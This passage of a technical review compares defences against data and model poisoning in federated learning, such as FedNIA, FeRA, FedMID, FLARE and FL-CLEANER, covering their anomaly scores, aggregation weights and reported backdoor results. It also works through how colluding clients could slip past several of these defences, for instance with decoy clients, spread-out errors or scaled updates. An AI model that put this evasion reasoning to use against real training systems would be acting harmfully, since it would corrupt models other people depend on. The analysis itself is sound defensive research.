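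The score should rise when an untargeted attack damages the hidden layers. It can't detect changes to the final layer, such as swapped output weights for cats and dogs, because the server takes the embeddings before that layer. If a label-flipping attacker swaps the labels of whole classes, the images still fall into the same ten groups, and a network could learn to separate them perfectly under the wrong names. FedGraM can detect such a client only because the client starts from a correctly trained global model, and training on the swapped labels temporarily disrupts that model's embeddings.

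A model can also separate embeddings well without classifying images well. Embeddings at right angles to each other have the lowest possible norm, even if they are unrelated to what the images show. The FedGraM paper describes an attack on its own defence in which malicious clients exploit this by ignoring the labels and training only to push the embeddings of all images apart.

### FeRA: clients that change too little

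Obioma and colleagues start from the opposite idea to FedNIA's, and their defence, FeRA, treats too little variation as suspicious. They expect an attacker to train its model towards a narrow, stable response, because a backdoor has to keep working over many rounds while honest updates change the model. Honest clients with varied data should change the model in more varied ways.

In FeRA, the server runs 64 images through each local model and the global model. For each image, it subtracts the global model's penultimate-layer output from the local model's, which gives 64 shifts per local model. FeRA then calculates two numbers from these shifts. The first is their variance along the direction in which they vary most, which is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The second is their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of all their squared components.

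The variance and the overall size of the shifts can differ greatly. With two images and two units, if a client shifts both outputs by (3, 0), the variance is zero because the shifts are identical. If it shifts one output by (3, 0) and the other by (−3, 0), the variance is 18. The overall size is 4.2 in both cases. Computing the covariance matrix involves subtracting the mean, which removes any shift that all images share. Obioma and colleagues overlook this when they state that the squared size equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues.

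FeRA rescales both numbers by their spread across clients and combines them, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A low combined score isn't enough to flag a client, because an honest client with little data may also change its model only slightly. FeRA's consistency filter flags a client only if all of the following hold:

- its combined score is in the lower half of the clients;
- the cosine similarity between its parameters and the global model's is in the lower half;
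- its highest cosine similarity to any other client is in the top 40%.

If the three conditions were independent, an honest client would meet them all by chance 10% of the time. They aren't, since a client whose changes have little effect on clean images usually keeps its parameters close to the global model's as well. The filter flags a less common combination, in which a client moves its parameters comparatively far from the global model with little effect on clean images, and at least one other client does much the same. That fits a group of attackers installing the same backdoor. A lone attacker may escape detection because no other client resembles it.

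A second filter flags clients that change too much. It divides each client's variance by the median variance and compares this ratio with the typical spread of ratios across clients. If five clients have ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median distance from 1.0 is 0.1, and the filter allows six times that, so its limit is 1.6. An attacker that triples its update roughly triples the shifts, which raises the variance ninefold. FeRA needs this filter because an attack called Anticipate, which accounts for future updates, passes the consistency filter. FeRA keeps the clients that either filter flags but cuts their weight to a tenth.

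In the FeRA experiments, the five largest eigenvalues were on average 68% lower for malicious clients than for honest ones. Obioma and colleagues argue that this is because triggered images all map to a small region of the hidden layer. That explanation fits the finding only partly, since the server measures the variance on images without a trigger. Other features of the attacks, such as limits on the size of the update, might also keep the shifts small.

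### Heat maps

Another way to summarise a model is to find which parts of an image its prediction depends on. *GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GradCAM, an existing technique for explaining image classifiers, to produce one heat map per local model. All the maps in a round come from the same image, which the server picks at random from its test data.

The last convolutional layer has many filters, and each produces a map $A^m$ of where in the image it found its feature. GradCAM calculates how much the score $Y$ for a class would change if each value in the map increased a little, and averages these gradients over all $P$ positions to get the filter's weight. The heat map $H$ is the weighted sum of the maps, without its negative values:

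$$\alpha_m=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^m_j}\qquad H=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_m\alpha_mA^m\right)$$

Suppose there are two positions and two filters. The first filter has the map (1, 0) and a weight of 0.5, and the second has the map (0, 2) and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is (0.5, −2), so the first position supports the prediction and the second counts against it. The heat map replaces the negative value with zero, giving (0.5, 0).

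The server then trains an autoencoder on the heat maps of all the local models, including the malicious ones, and scores each client by the average error in its reconstructed map. With no reference for a correct map, the server relies on the autoencoder learning common patterns better than rare ones. It permanently excludes only clients that are suspicious in several rounds. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical defence, LayerCAM-AE, which produces finer maps by weighting each position separately instead of using one weight per filter.

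Both papers address an untargeted attacker who intercepts honest updates and makes a harmful one that stays within a set Euclidean distance of the global model. A heat map could well reveal such a model, since small changes in parameters can add up to a large change in what the network responds to. A backdoor is harder to detect this way because, on a clean picture of a bird, a backdoored model may depend on the same wings and beak as an honest one, and its heat map changes only when the trigger is present.

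Training the autoencoder on all clients' maps works best when attackers are few and their maps differ. In the GradCAM-AE experiments, 2 of 20 clients were malicious. If 9 of 20 sent the same malicious model, the autoencoder would train on nine copies of one map and eleven different honest maps. It would probably reconstruct the malicious map best, giving the honest clients higher errors.

The maps can also contain very little information. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction by its last convolutional layer, so the map for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has a single value. A version adapted to small images keeps a 4 × 4 grid. If every region counts against the class, the whole map is zero, which should be one of the easiest patterns for an autoencoder to reproduce.

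### Too different or too consistent?

The table lists what counts as suspicious under each defence, and which attacks the defence should detect or could miss, judging by how its score works.

| Defence | Suspicious sign | Should detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNIA | Unusual average activations on noise | Label flipping, random parameters | Backdoors that stay inactive on noise |
| FL-CLEANER | Unfamiliar deviations on clean images | Reversed, constant or noisy parameters | Backdoors that stay inactive on clean images |
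| DeepSight | An update concentrated on few classes | Backdoors trained on many triggered images | Weak backdoors, untargeted attacks on all classes |
| FedGraM | Overlapping classes | Damage to the hidden layers | Backdoors, changes to the final layer |
| FeRA | Too little change in a suspicious combination, or far too much change | Coordinated backdoors, scaled updates | A lone attacker who makes moderate changes |
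| GradCAM-AE, LayerCAM-AE | A rare heat map | Untargeted attacks by a few clients | Backdoors, many attackers with the same map |

FedNIA and FeRA differ most on a client that returns the global model unchanged. For FedNIA this is the ideal client, because its activations are exactly those on which the server trained the autoencoder. For FeRA its shifts are all zero, which gives it the lowest possible combined score, and it avoids the consistency filter only because its parameters also match the global model's perfectly. A hospital that treats mostly children may well have a model that deviates from the global model on noise. This counts against it in FedNIA, but the large and varied changes that its data causes would help it pass FeRA's consistency filter.

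The evidence also appears to conflict. In the FLARE experiments, backdoored models stood out by their distance from the honest ones, while Obioma and colleagues found that backdoored models changed less than honest ones. Both can be true, because a client that shifts all its outputs by the same large amount ends up far from the others even though its shifts have no variance. The experiments also differ in when the attacks start. On CIFAR-10, FeRA's attackers begin only after 2,000 rounds of clean training, when the global model already fits the ordinary task and an attacker has little to change apart from the backdoor.

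Neither deviation nor consistency is a reliable sign of poisoning by itself. An attacker who knows what the server checks can make its model more typical if the server looks only for deviation, or add variation if it looks only for consistency. FeRA uses two filters, which makes both tactics harder but requires setting more thresholds.

### When the global model is already poisoned

FedNIA, DeepSight and FeRA all use the current global model as a reference, and an earlier attack may have poisoned that model. Hallaji and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much about this. The server fixes the global model before clients submit their updates, so clients can't influence the reference used to judge those updates. And as long as most clients are honest, their updates dominate the global model.

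The second reason is weaker for backdoors. Honest clients have no triggered images, so their training does little to remove a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor's strength ranges from 0 in a clean model to 1 when it is fully installed. In each round, a malicious client moves its model half of the remaining way to 1, but an honest client moves its model only 5% of the way to 0. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the server averages all the models, the backdoor settles at a strength of about 0.71, where the two groups' changes cancel out. The table shows how much each kind of client changes its model at different strengths.

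| Backdoor strength in the global model | Change by a malicious client | Change by an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At 0.71, the malicious clients still deviate four times as much as the honest ones, but their deviation is less than a third of what it was at first, so ordinary differences between clients can hide it more easily. Above about 0.91, the honest clients deviate more. Gradual poisoning never reaches that point in this example, but a single round of model replacement could. A server that excludes deviating clients would then protect the backdoor by excluding honest clients.

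For FedNIA, the danger is greatest early in training. Hallaji and colleagues attribute its slow start to the autoencoder, which has to learn before it is useful. An attacker who takes part from the first round could therefore influence the reference before the server can judge clients properly. FeRA's consistency filter may even work better with a poisoned reference, because it looks for clients that change little, and a malicious client has less to change once the backdoor is in place.

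FedGraM avoids the problem because it scores each local model without using the global model. If poor training or an earlier attack has made all the models worse at separating classes, the server can still rank them. The heat-map defences have no fixed reference either, but if the global model already depends on the wrong parts of an image, most local models will too, and the autoencoder will learn that pattern as normal.

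The server trains FL-CLEANER's autoencoder before any client contributes, so later poisoning can't affect it. Poisoning can affect the geometric median because the server computes it from the current local models. If those models all inherit a backdoor from the global model, the server subtracts the backdoor's effect along with everything else they have in common, and a client that had removed the backdoor would be the one with unusual activations.

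## Turning scores into aggregation weights

After comparing the local models, the server must decide how much weight to give each client's update in the global model. It could exclude suspicious clients or only reduce their weights. Either way, it needs a standard for what is suspicious. Because normal scores change during training, most defences compare each client's score with the others from the same round. This causes problems when a round has no attackers, or too many.

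### FedMID's weights

In FedMID, a client's anomaly score in a layer is the median of its distances to the other clients. Han and colleagues prefer the median to the average because malicious models tend to resemble each other. Suppose four of ten clients send the same malicious model, the distance between two honest models is 2, and the distance between an honest and a malicious model is 3. An honest client's average distance to the other nine is 2.4, but a malicious client's is only 2.0 because its distance to the other three malicious clients is zero. The median is 2 for an honest client and 3 for a malicious one, so it correctly gives the malicious clients the higher anomaly score.

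The server rescales the scores in each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It averages them over all layers, reverses the sign and rescales again. The most normal client now has a normality $s_i$ of 1 and the least normal has 0. The raw weight is

$$a_i=\mathrm{clamp}\left(\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}+0.5\right)$$

where the clamp turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. A normality above 0.62 therefore gives full weight, and one below 0.38 gives none. Two further rules assign full weight to the better half of the clients, rounded up, and zero to the worst client. The second rule is redundant, since the formula already gives the worst client zero. Finally, the server divides each raw weight by the number of clients whose weight isn't zero. The amount of data a client claims to have plays no part.

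Here is the calculation for five clients and a single layer:

| Anomaly score | Normality | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The final weights add up to about 0.77, so the global model takes a smaller step than usual. If all five clients sent an update of +0.3 for some parameter, that parameter would move by only 0.23. This happens because the server counts the fourth client as a whole client when dividing, even though that client contributes almost nothing. If its score were 2.3 instead of 2.2, its weight would be zero, the server would divide by three, and the step would be full size. Dividing by the sum of the raw weights would avoid this jump.

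Suppose that all five clients are honest and their scores are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04. Rescaling stretches these small differences over the whole range, giving normalities of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The first three clients get full weight, the third only because it belongs to the better half. The other two get zero weight, although their scores are at most 4% above the lowest.

Rescaling each layer separately has a similar effect. Suppose a backdoor is visible in one of ten layers, where the attacker scores 1 and honest clients score close to 0. If the scores in the other nine layers are random, the attacker averages about 0.55 and an honest client about 0.45. These averages vary randomly by about 0.09, so an honest client can easily have the highest one.

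An attacker with two clients could also use one as a decoy. If the last client in the table had a score of 30 instead of 3.0, the fourth client would get full weight because its normality would rise from 0.40 to 0.96. The server could prevent this by rescaling with the median and the typical spread, which a single extreme value hardly affects.

### FLARE's neighbour counts

In FLARE, each local model "votes" for the half of the models that are nearest to it by maximum mean discrepancy. The server counts the votes $c_i$ for each client and turns them into weights with a softmax function:

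$$S_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(c_k/\tau)}$$

Wang and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1, so a client with five more votes than another gets $e^5\approx148$ times as much weight. The weights always add up to one.

They considered using average discrepancies instead of votes, but colluding clients can lower their averages by sending nearly identical models, as in the example with four attackers. An accomplice can give an attacker only one vote, however similar their models are. If each of the ten clients in that example votes for five others, the six honest clients all vote for each other, so each gets at least five votes. Each attacker votes for its three accomplices and two honest clients, so each attacker gets three votes.

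The attackers can still influence which honest clients get the most weight. Their models are identical, so all four vote for the same two honest clients, which get nine votes each while the other four honest clients get five each. The softmax gives those two clients 48% of the weight each. The other four honest clients share 3.5%, and the attackers share 0.5%. Raising the temperature to 3 would spread the weight more evenly among the honest clients but also raise the attackers' share to 15%.

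The right temperature depends on the number of clients. Wang and colleagues used ten clients by default. With 100 clients, each would vote for about 50 others, and a client with 20 more votes than another would get 485 million times the weight. A few honest clients near the centre of the group could then determine the whole update.

Softmax weights are also never exactly zero. The four attackers' combined weight of 0.5% is about one eightieth of the 40% they would have under equal weights. They could offset this by multiplying their updates by 80. Scaling would move their models further from the honest ones, but the attackers' models would still vote for each other. FLARE's aggregation formula doesn't limit the length of updates, so the server would need a separate limit.

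### Thresholds and gaps

Other defences exclude some clients and average the updates from the rest. FedCAM, the predecessor of FL-CLEANER, excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above the average. Ben Ghali and colleagues object that this removes almost half of the clients even when all of them are honest.

FedNIA's threshold is higher. The server excludes client $i$ if its error $e_i$ satisfies

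$$e_i>\mu+\lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean error in the round and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Hallaji and colleagues tested values of 1, 2 and 3 for $\lambda$. A low value led the server to exclude more honest clients, and a high value led it to miss more malicious ones. They chose 2 as a compromise.

They justify the form of the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which says that at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of any distribution can lie $\lambda$ standard deviations or more above its mean. They don't mention that, with $\lambda=2$, the server can therefore never exclude as many as a fifth of the clients, whatever the clients send. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, each with an error of 1, and the honest clients have errors of 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the threshold is exactly 1 and the server keeps all ten attackers. With five attackers, the threshold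 would be 0.7 and the server would exclude them all.

Hallaji and colleagues assume only that attackers are a minority, and their experiments include this case of 10 attackers among 50 clients. At most nine of the ten could be excluded in any round, so any robustness FedNIA shows there can't come from removing every attacker. The server could set $\lambda$ to 1, which raises the limit to half of the clients, or recalculate and reapply the threshold after each exclusion.

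FL-CLEANER instead uses a gap in the clients' reconstruction errors. The server sorts the clients by error and accepts the one with the lowest. It then accepts each next client whose error is at most $\delta$ higher than that of the last accepted client. At the first larger gap, it stops and excludes the remaining clients. Ben Ghali and colleagues call this trust propagation and set $\delta$ to 0.3 times the difference between the highest and lowest errors.

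The table shows which clients each rule would exclude in the two earlier examples, treating the anomaly scores as errors.

| Rule | Scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.2, 3.0 | Scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| FedMID | 3.0, and almost 2.2 | 1.03 and 1.04 |
| FedCAM (average) | 2.2 and 3.0 | 1.03 and 1.04 |
| FedNIA ($\lambda=2$) | None | None |
| FL-CLEANER | 2.2 and 3.0 | None |

FL-CLEANER does best here, but the second example favors it because the scores are evenly spaced. If the last score were 1.05 instead of 1.04, $\delta$ would be 0.015 and the server would exclude that client. Large relative gaps are common in small groups. If honest clients' errors were spread uniformly at random, a gap of more than 0.3 times the range would appear in almost every round with five clients and in about half of the rounds with ten, but in only about two rounds in a million with 50. Ben Ghali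 and colleagues report that FL-CLEANER excluded less than 1% of honest clients when there was no attack, but they sampled 50 clients per round, and a federation of ten hospitals shouldn't expect a rate that low.

Colluding clients could also try to fill the gap by spreading out their errors. If honest clients have errors between 1.0 and 1.2 and the highest error is 3.0, $\delta$ is 0.6. Four attackers with errors of 1.7, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 would then each be within $\delta$ of the client with the next lower error, so the server would accept them all. The attackers would have to predict their errors fairly well without access to the server's autoencoder.

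### The cost of excluding honest clients

Excluding a few honest clients does little harm if they are different ones each round. Averaging three similar updates instead of five multiplies the variance of the result by 5/3, but the excluded clients' data still reaches the global model in other rounds. The harm is greater if the server keeps excluding the same clients because their data is unusual. A hospital that treats mostly children might then never influence the model, which would remain worse for children. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives.

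Some rules exclude clients in every round by design. FedMID always gives at least one client zero weight, and FedGraM always removes 30% of the models. FedMID's standard experiments provide little evidence of how much this harms the global model when nobody attacks. They use 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and the server samples 10 per round, so only about one round in 23 has no attacker.

Keeping a malicious client can be worse than losing an honest one. Ben Ghali and colleagues argue that a single untargeted attacker can ruin the global model in one round, so they exclude suspicious clients completely. FeRA instead cuts a suspicious client's weight to a tenth, which preserves some of the contribution of a wrongly flagged honest client but also some of an attacker's.

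### When most of the sampled clients are malicious

If six of ten clients send the same malicious model, comparisons between clients favour the attackers. In FedMID, a malicious client's median distance to the others is zero, because five of the other nine models are identical to its own. Even with perfect scores, FedMID would give at least one attacker full weight, because it gives full weight to five clients and only four are honest. In FLARE, each attacker gets at least five votes and each honest client only three. FL-CLEANER subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations, which now matches the attackers' activations, so the honest clients are the ones that deviate. FedNIA compares clients with the previous global model, so its scores may still be right, but its threshold can't exclude six clients out of ten.

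*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) makes the general point that no aggregation rule can reliably tell honest from malicious updates in such a round if it has only the parameters that clients sent in that round. If $f$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server samples $k$ at random, the chance of a malicious majority is

$$P=\sum_{i>k/2}\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly $i$ malicious clients. Over $W$ independent rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority is $1-(1-P)^W$. The table gives the results for 150 clients, 30 of them malicious.

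| Clients sampled per round | Chance in one round | Chance in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 213 | 90% |
| 20 | 1 in 5,600 | 9% |
| 30 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.2% |

Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten characters under these conditions for 500 rounds, using a robust form of the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Rounds in which most sampled clients were malicious can explain the failures with very small samples. Such rounds are too rare with 20 clients to fully explain the failures, so rounds in which attackers made up nearly half of the sample probably also harmed training.

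Allouah and colleagues also derive a sample size that is large enough to avoid a malicious majority in all $T$ rounds with probability $p$. If $q$ is the malicious share of the population, it is

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{-\frac12\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big)}\right\rceil+2$$

For 500 rounds, a malicious share of 20% and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 57 clients. The exact calculation shows that 30 are enough, so the formula overestimates the number needed.

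These figures apply when all clients are equally likely to take part. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) consider attackers who are available more often than honest clients. If the 30 malicious clients are always online and each of the 120 honest ones is online a quarter of the time, about half of the available clients are malicious on average. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server wait or skip the round when too few clients are available, and limit the weight of clients that participate unusually often.

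They also stress that a malicious majority doesn't always ruin the model, since the outcome depends on the attack, the honest updates and the aggregation rule. Later honest rounds may repair a small loss of accuracy and can overwrite a backdoor, although Ben Ghali and colleagues describe an attack, Neurotoxin, that makes overwriting less likely by not changing the parameters with the largest gradients.

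The experiments with these four defences hardly test rounds in which most clients are malicious. FedMID's default setup has four attackers and samples ten clients, so the attackers can't be a majority. FLARE's setup has ten clients, who all take part in every round, and at most three are attackers. FedNIA's has at most ten attackers among 50 clients. In FL-CLEANER's setup, 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 50, so a malicious majority is extremely unlikely.

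A server with trusted data can defend against poisoning even when most clients are malicious. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the server measures each local model's error on its own data and uses only the best-performing updates. The method needs only one honest client per round because it doesn't judge clients by how much they agree with each other. But a backdoored model can have a low error on clean data, so ranking by error works better against untargeted attacks.

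## Results against attackers who ignore the defence

Most published tests of output-based defences use attackers who behave the same way whatever defence the server runs. Passing such a test is a minimum requirement, because a real attacker may study the defence first. The FLARE experiments date from 2022 and the FedMID experiments from 2024, so they tested these defences against the attacks of their time.

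Han and colleagues compared FedMID with the plain average and ten parameter-based defences on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers, with ten digit classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They used 20 clients, four of them malicious throughout. In each of the 100 rounds, the server drew ten clients, and each trained a ResNet-18 for one pass over its share of the unevenly split data.

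### Backdoors in the FedMID experiments

The attackers stamped a 5 × 5 pattern in the bottom right corner of 50% or 80% of their images and gave all the stamped images the same label. The table gives the attack success rate (in %), averaged over the last ten rounds, for FedMID and seven of the other methods. RFA replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
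|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.9 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 96.1 |
| Median | 70.6 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 96.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.0 | 36.5 | 21.4 | 97.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.4 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| FLTrust | 43.4 | 44.1 | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| RFA | 44.8 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| FedCPA | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.7 |
| FedMID | 11.8 | 0.6 | 20.9 | 0.6 |

FedMID's 11.8% on CIFAR-10 is close to the lowest ASR possible in this test. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to the attacker's chosen class, so if the test includes them, even a perfect model that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10%. Han and colleagues seem to have included them. In an easier setup with five clients, FedMID reached 88.8% accuracy and its ASR was still 10.2%. If those images were left out, a model with that accuracy should put only about 1% of triggered images in the attacker's class, assuming its errors are spread evenly.

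Excluding the images that belong to the target class gives a better estimate of the damage. If the models classified all of those correctly, they also assigned about 45% of the other images to the target class under the plain average, 9% under FedCPA and 2% under FedMID, either because of the trigger or by ordinary error. An ASR of 0.6% on TinyImageNet is close to the minimum, since each class has 0.5% of the images.

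About a fifth of SVHN's test images show the digit 1. If 1 was the attackers' label, an ASR of 21% means the backdoor hardly worked, even under the plain average. Every method except FoolsGold, which looks for suspiciously similar updates, had an ASR between 20.9% and 23.6%, so the SVHN test hardly distinguishes the defences.

FedMID's lead over FedCPA in the ASR is also limited to CIFAR-10, as the two are within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the other three datasets. They differ more in accuracy. Under the same backdoor attack, FedMID had 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FedCPA had 68.7%, while on CIFAR-100 they had 48.2% and 39.8%. FedCPA may have stopped the backdoor there partly by giving honest clients too little weight. On TinyImageNet, though, FedMID was less accurate than the plain average, at 36.1% compared with 38.8%.

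### How much the figures vary

For some of the averages in the table, the ASR varied widely between rounds. With plain averaging on CIFAR-100, the mean ASR over the last ten rounds was 48.1%, with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. An ASR of 0% in five rounds and about 96% in the other five would give those figures. The swings may occur because the number of attackers in the sample changes from round to round. Stopping the run a few rounds earlier could have produced a very different average.

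Han and colleagues don't mention repeating the whole experiment, and the standard deviations don't show how much the results would differ if they did. Their tests with different shares of attackers give some idea of this variation. The table shows the ASR (in %) for the CIFAR-10 backdoor.

| Method | 10% malicious | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.4 | 40.1 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
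| Trimmed mean | 36.0 | 45.4 | 19.0 | 59.6 |
| FedCPA | 13.3 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| FedMID | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

The trimmed mean's 19.0% ASR against four attackers is probably a fluke, since there is little reason for it to work much better against four than against three or five. In a repeat of the four-attacker test with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging for uneven data, the trimmed mean's ASR was 54.0%. FedMID's results barely change across the table, which is stronger evidence for it than any single comparison.

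FedMID also had the lowest attack success rate against the backdoor version of "A Little Is Enough", at 11.9%. Multi-Krum and FedCPA were next at 23.2% and 23.6%, but with standard deviations of 14 and 19 points.

### Backdoors in the FLARE experiments

Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with ten clients, one of them malicious. The clients had equal shares of the data. All of them took part in each of the 20 rounds and made five training passes per round. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of tissue images. Each result is an average of three runs.

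The attacker trained its model on the backdoor and on clean data while keeping its update close to the average honest update. Wang and colleagues used two versions of this attack, one designed to get past Krum and the other the median. The trigger in the main table of results is a natural feature. In a clothing dataset, for example, the attacker can label everything with stripes as a sweater.

Under FLARE, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. It ranged from 8.3% to 91.7% under plain averaging and from 51.6% to 100% under Krum. FLTrust also reached 0% in two combinations, but its ASR was 40.0% in another. For pixel triggers, Wang and colleagues plot the global model's confidence in the attacker's label instead of the ASR. Under FLARE, this confidence was close to zero by the last round.

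The 0% figures may come from very few images. All but three of the 42 success rates in the table are multiples of 1/60, allowing for rounding, which would fit a test with 20 targeted images in each of the three runs. With no successes in 60 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. If the three runs used the same 20 images, the attempts weren't independent and the uncertainty is greater. FLARE is still clearly better than Krum here, but the results can't show that the backdoor never works.

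### Newer backdoor tests

Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and a server that sampled half of the clients in each of 50 rounds. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, about an eighth of the image. The attacks were a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each attacker used a quarter of the square, and Neurotoxin, which makes a backdoor harder to overwrite. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and then the accuracy, both in %.

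| Dataset and attack | No defence | FLAME | FLDetector | FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DBA | 95.4 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 11.9 / 85.7 | 0.2 / 95.0 |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1 / 92.8 | 0.0 / 16.8 | 9.6 / 93.9 | 0.0 / 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DBA | 6.1 / 65.8 | 9.1 / 42.1 | 16.3 / 75.0 | 0.2 / 67.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100 / 59.6 | 23.4 / 54.1 | 43.9 / 71.4 | 0.3 / 69.1 |

FL-CLEANER has an ASR close to zero in every row, but two of the attacks reached only 6% and 9% without a defence, so there was little to stop. The successful attack on MNIST was hardly a backdoor in the usual sense, because accuracy without a defence was only 21.2%. A model that labels every image "3" would have an accuracy of about 10% and, if 3 is the attacker's label, an ASR of 100%. Of the four results, FL-CLEANER's success against Neurotoxin on Fashion-MNIST is therefore the best evidence that it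 works.

FL-CLEANER's accuracy results are less impressive. In both Fashion-MNIST tests, FLDetector kept more accuracy than FL-CLEANER, although it blocked less of the backdoor. All the models in these two tests were also far from fully trained, with accuracy of 75% or less. Wang and colleagues reached over 91% on the same dataset, with evenly divided data and fewer attackers.

A low ASR means little unless the model is also accurate. On MNIST, FLAME's model had an ASR of 0% but an accuracy of 9.8%, so it was too inaccurate to be useful.

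These success rates aren't directly comparable with FedMID's. Ben Ghali and colleagues must have left out images of the target class, since a model with 95% accuracy would otherwise have an attack success rate of about 10%. FL-CLEANER's 0.2% would be about 10% under the method Han and colleagues seem to have used.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 clients, of whom one to ten were malicious, over 500 rounds. They used handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported the results only in plots. FedNIA had the best overall results against each type of attack, and its attack success rate rose only slightly as they added attackers. But the backdoor was weak. They note that a single attacker hardly affected the global model even under plain averaging, so the tests with few attackers are weak evidence that FedNIA works.

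The attackers in these tests poisoned their data but didn't scale up their updates. With ten attackers among 50 clients, FedNIA's threshold always lets at least one malicious update through, but one unscaled update among about 40 honest ones has little influence. An attacker who scaled up such an update, as in model replacement, could do much more damage.

Hallaji and colleagues also used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods in each experiment and checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain. FedNIA ranked first for every type of attack, but its lead was not statistically significant over RFA for backdoors or over FLAME for label flipping. RFA and FLAME both work on parameters, so in this comparison looking at activations on noise had no proven advantage over the best parameter-based method for either attack.

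Obioma and colleagues evaluated FeRA on six datasets against nine attacks, a much wider range of attacks than in the FedMID or FLARE experiments. They report an average ASR of about 1.67% with non-IID data and clean accuracy within 1.5% of training without attackers. But an average can hide a weakness to one attack, and a defence's worst case matters most. Eight attacks with an ASR of 0.1% and one with 14.2% would also average 1.67%.

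### Untargeted attacks

In the FedMID experiments, the untargeted attackers gave random labels to 80% or 100% of their images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 75.1% to 67.8%, while FedMID reached 74.8%. FedMID wasn't the most accurate method on any of the four datasets, but it was never more than 1.2 points behind the best. The methods that came first were less consistent. FedCPA was best on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but trailed by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100. Bucket, which averages small groups of updates before applying a robust rule, was best on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but trailed by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10.

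A defence could gain even less against the untargeted version of "A Little Is Enough". FLTrust did best with 72.3% accuracy, and FedMID did no better than the plain average. Han and colleagues explain that the attackers keep their updates so close to the honest ones that the poisoned updates can't do much harm, so removing them hardly helps. Some defences did more damage than the attack. Accuracy was 59.4% with RFA and 54.5% with DnC, which removes updates that stand out along the direction of greatest variation.

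Wang and colleagues used stronger untargeted attacks, with three malicious clients out of ten. The attackers pushed the global model away from the direction honest training would move it, using one version of the attack tailored to Krum and another tailored to the trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean version did the most damage on the tissue images, where accuracy fell to 18.0% under the plain average and 22.3% under the trimmed mean. Accuracy was 77.5% with FLARE, close to its 78.2% without an attack, and 74.1% with Bulyan, a parameter-based rule.

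FLARE's advantage over FLTrust depended on the dataset. Under the attack tailored to Krum, their accuracies were within 0.3 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on the tissue images FLTrust had 11.6% accuracy and FLARE had 76.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity, which FLTrust uses, becomes meaningless for models with very many parameters. This would be consistent with FLTrust doing well on the other two datasets only if the networks for them were much smaller.

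*FedGraM* tests the most varied untargeted attacks of these papers, with seven attacks and 13 other defences for comparison. The server sampled 50 of the 500 clients in each round. The table shows accuracy (in %) on CIFAR-10 when 15% of the clients were malicious. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update points away from the honest average but stays no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

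| Defence | "A Little Is Enough" | Attack by Fang and colleagues | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 48.8 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| RONI | 62.4 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
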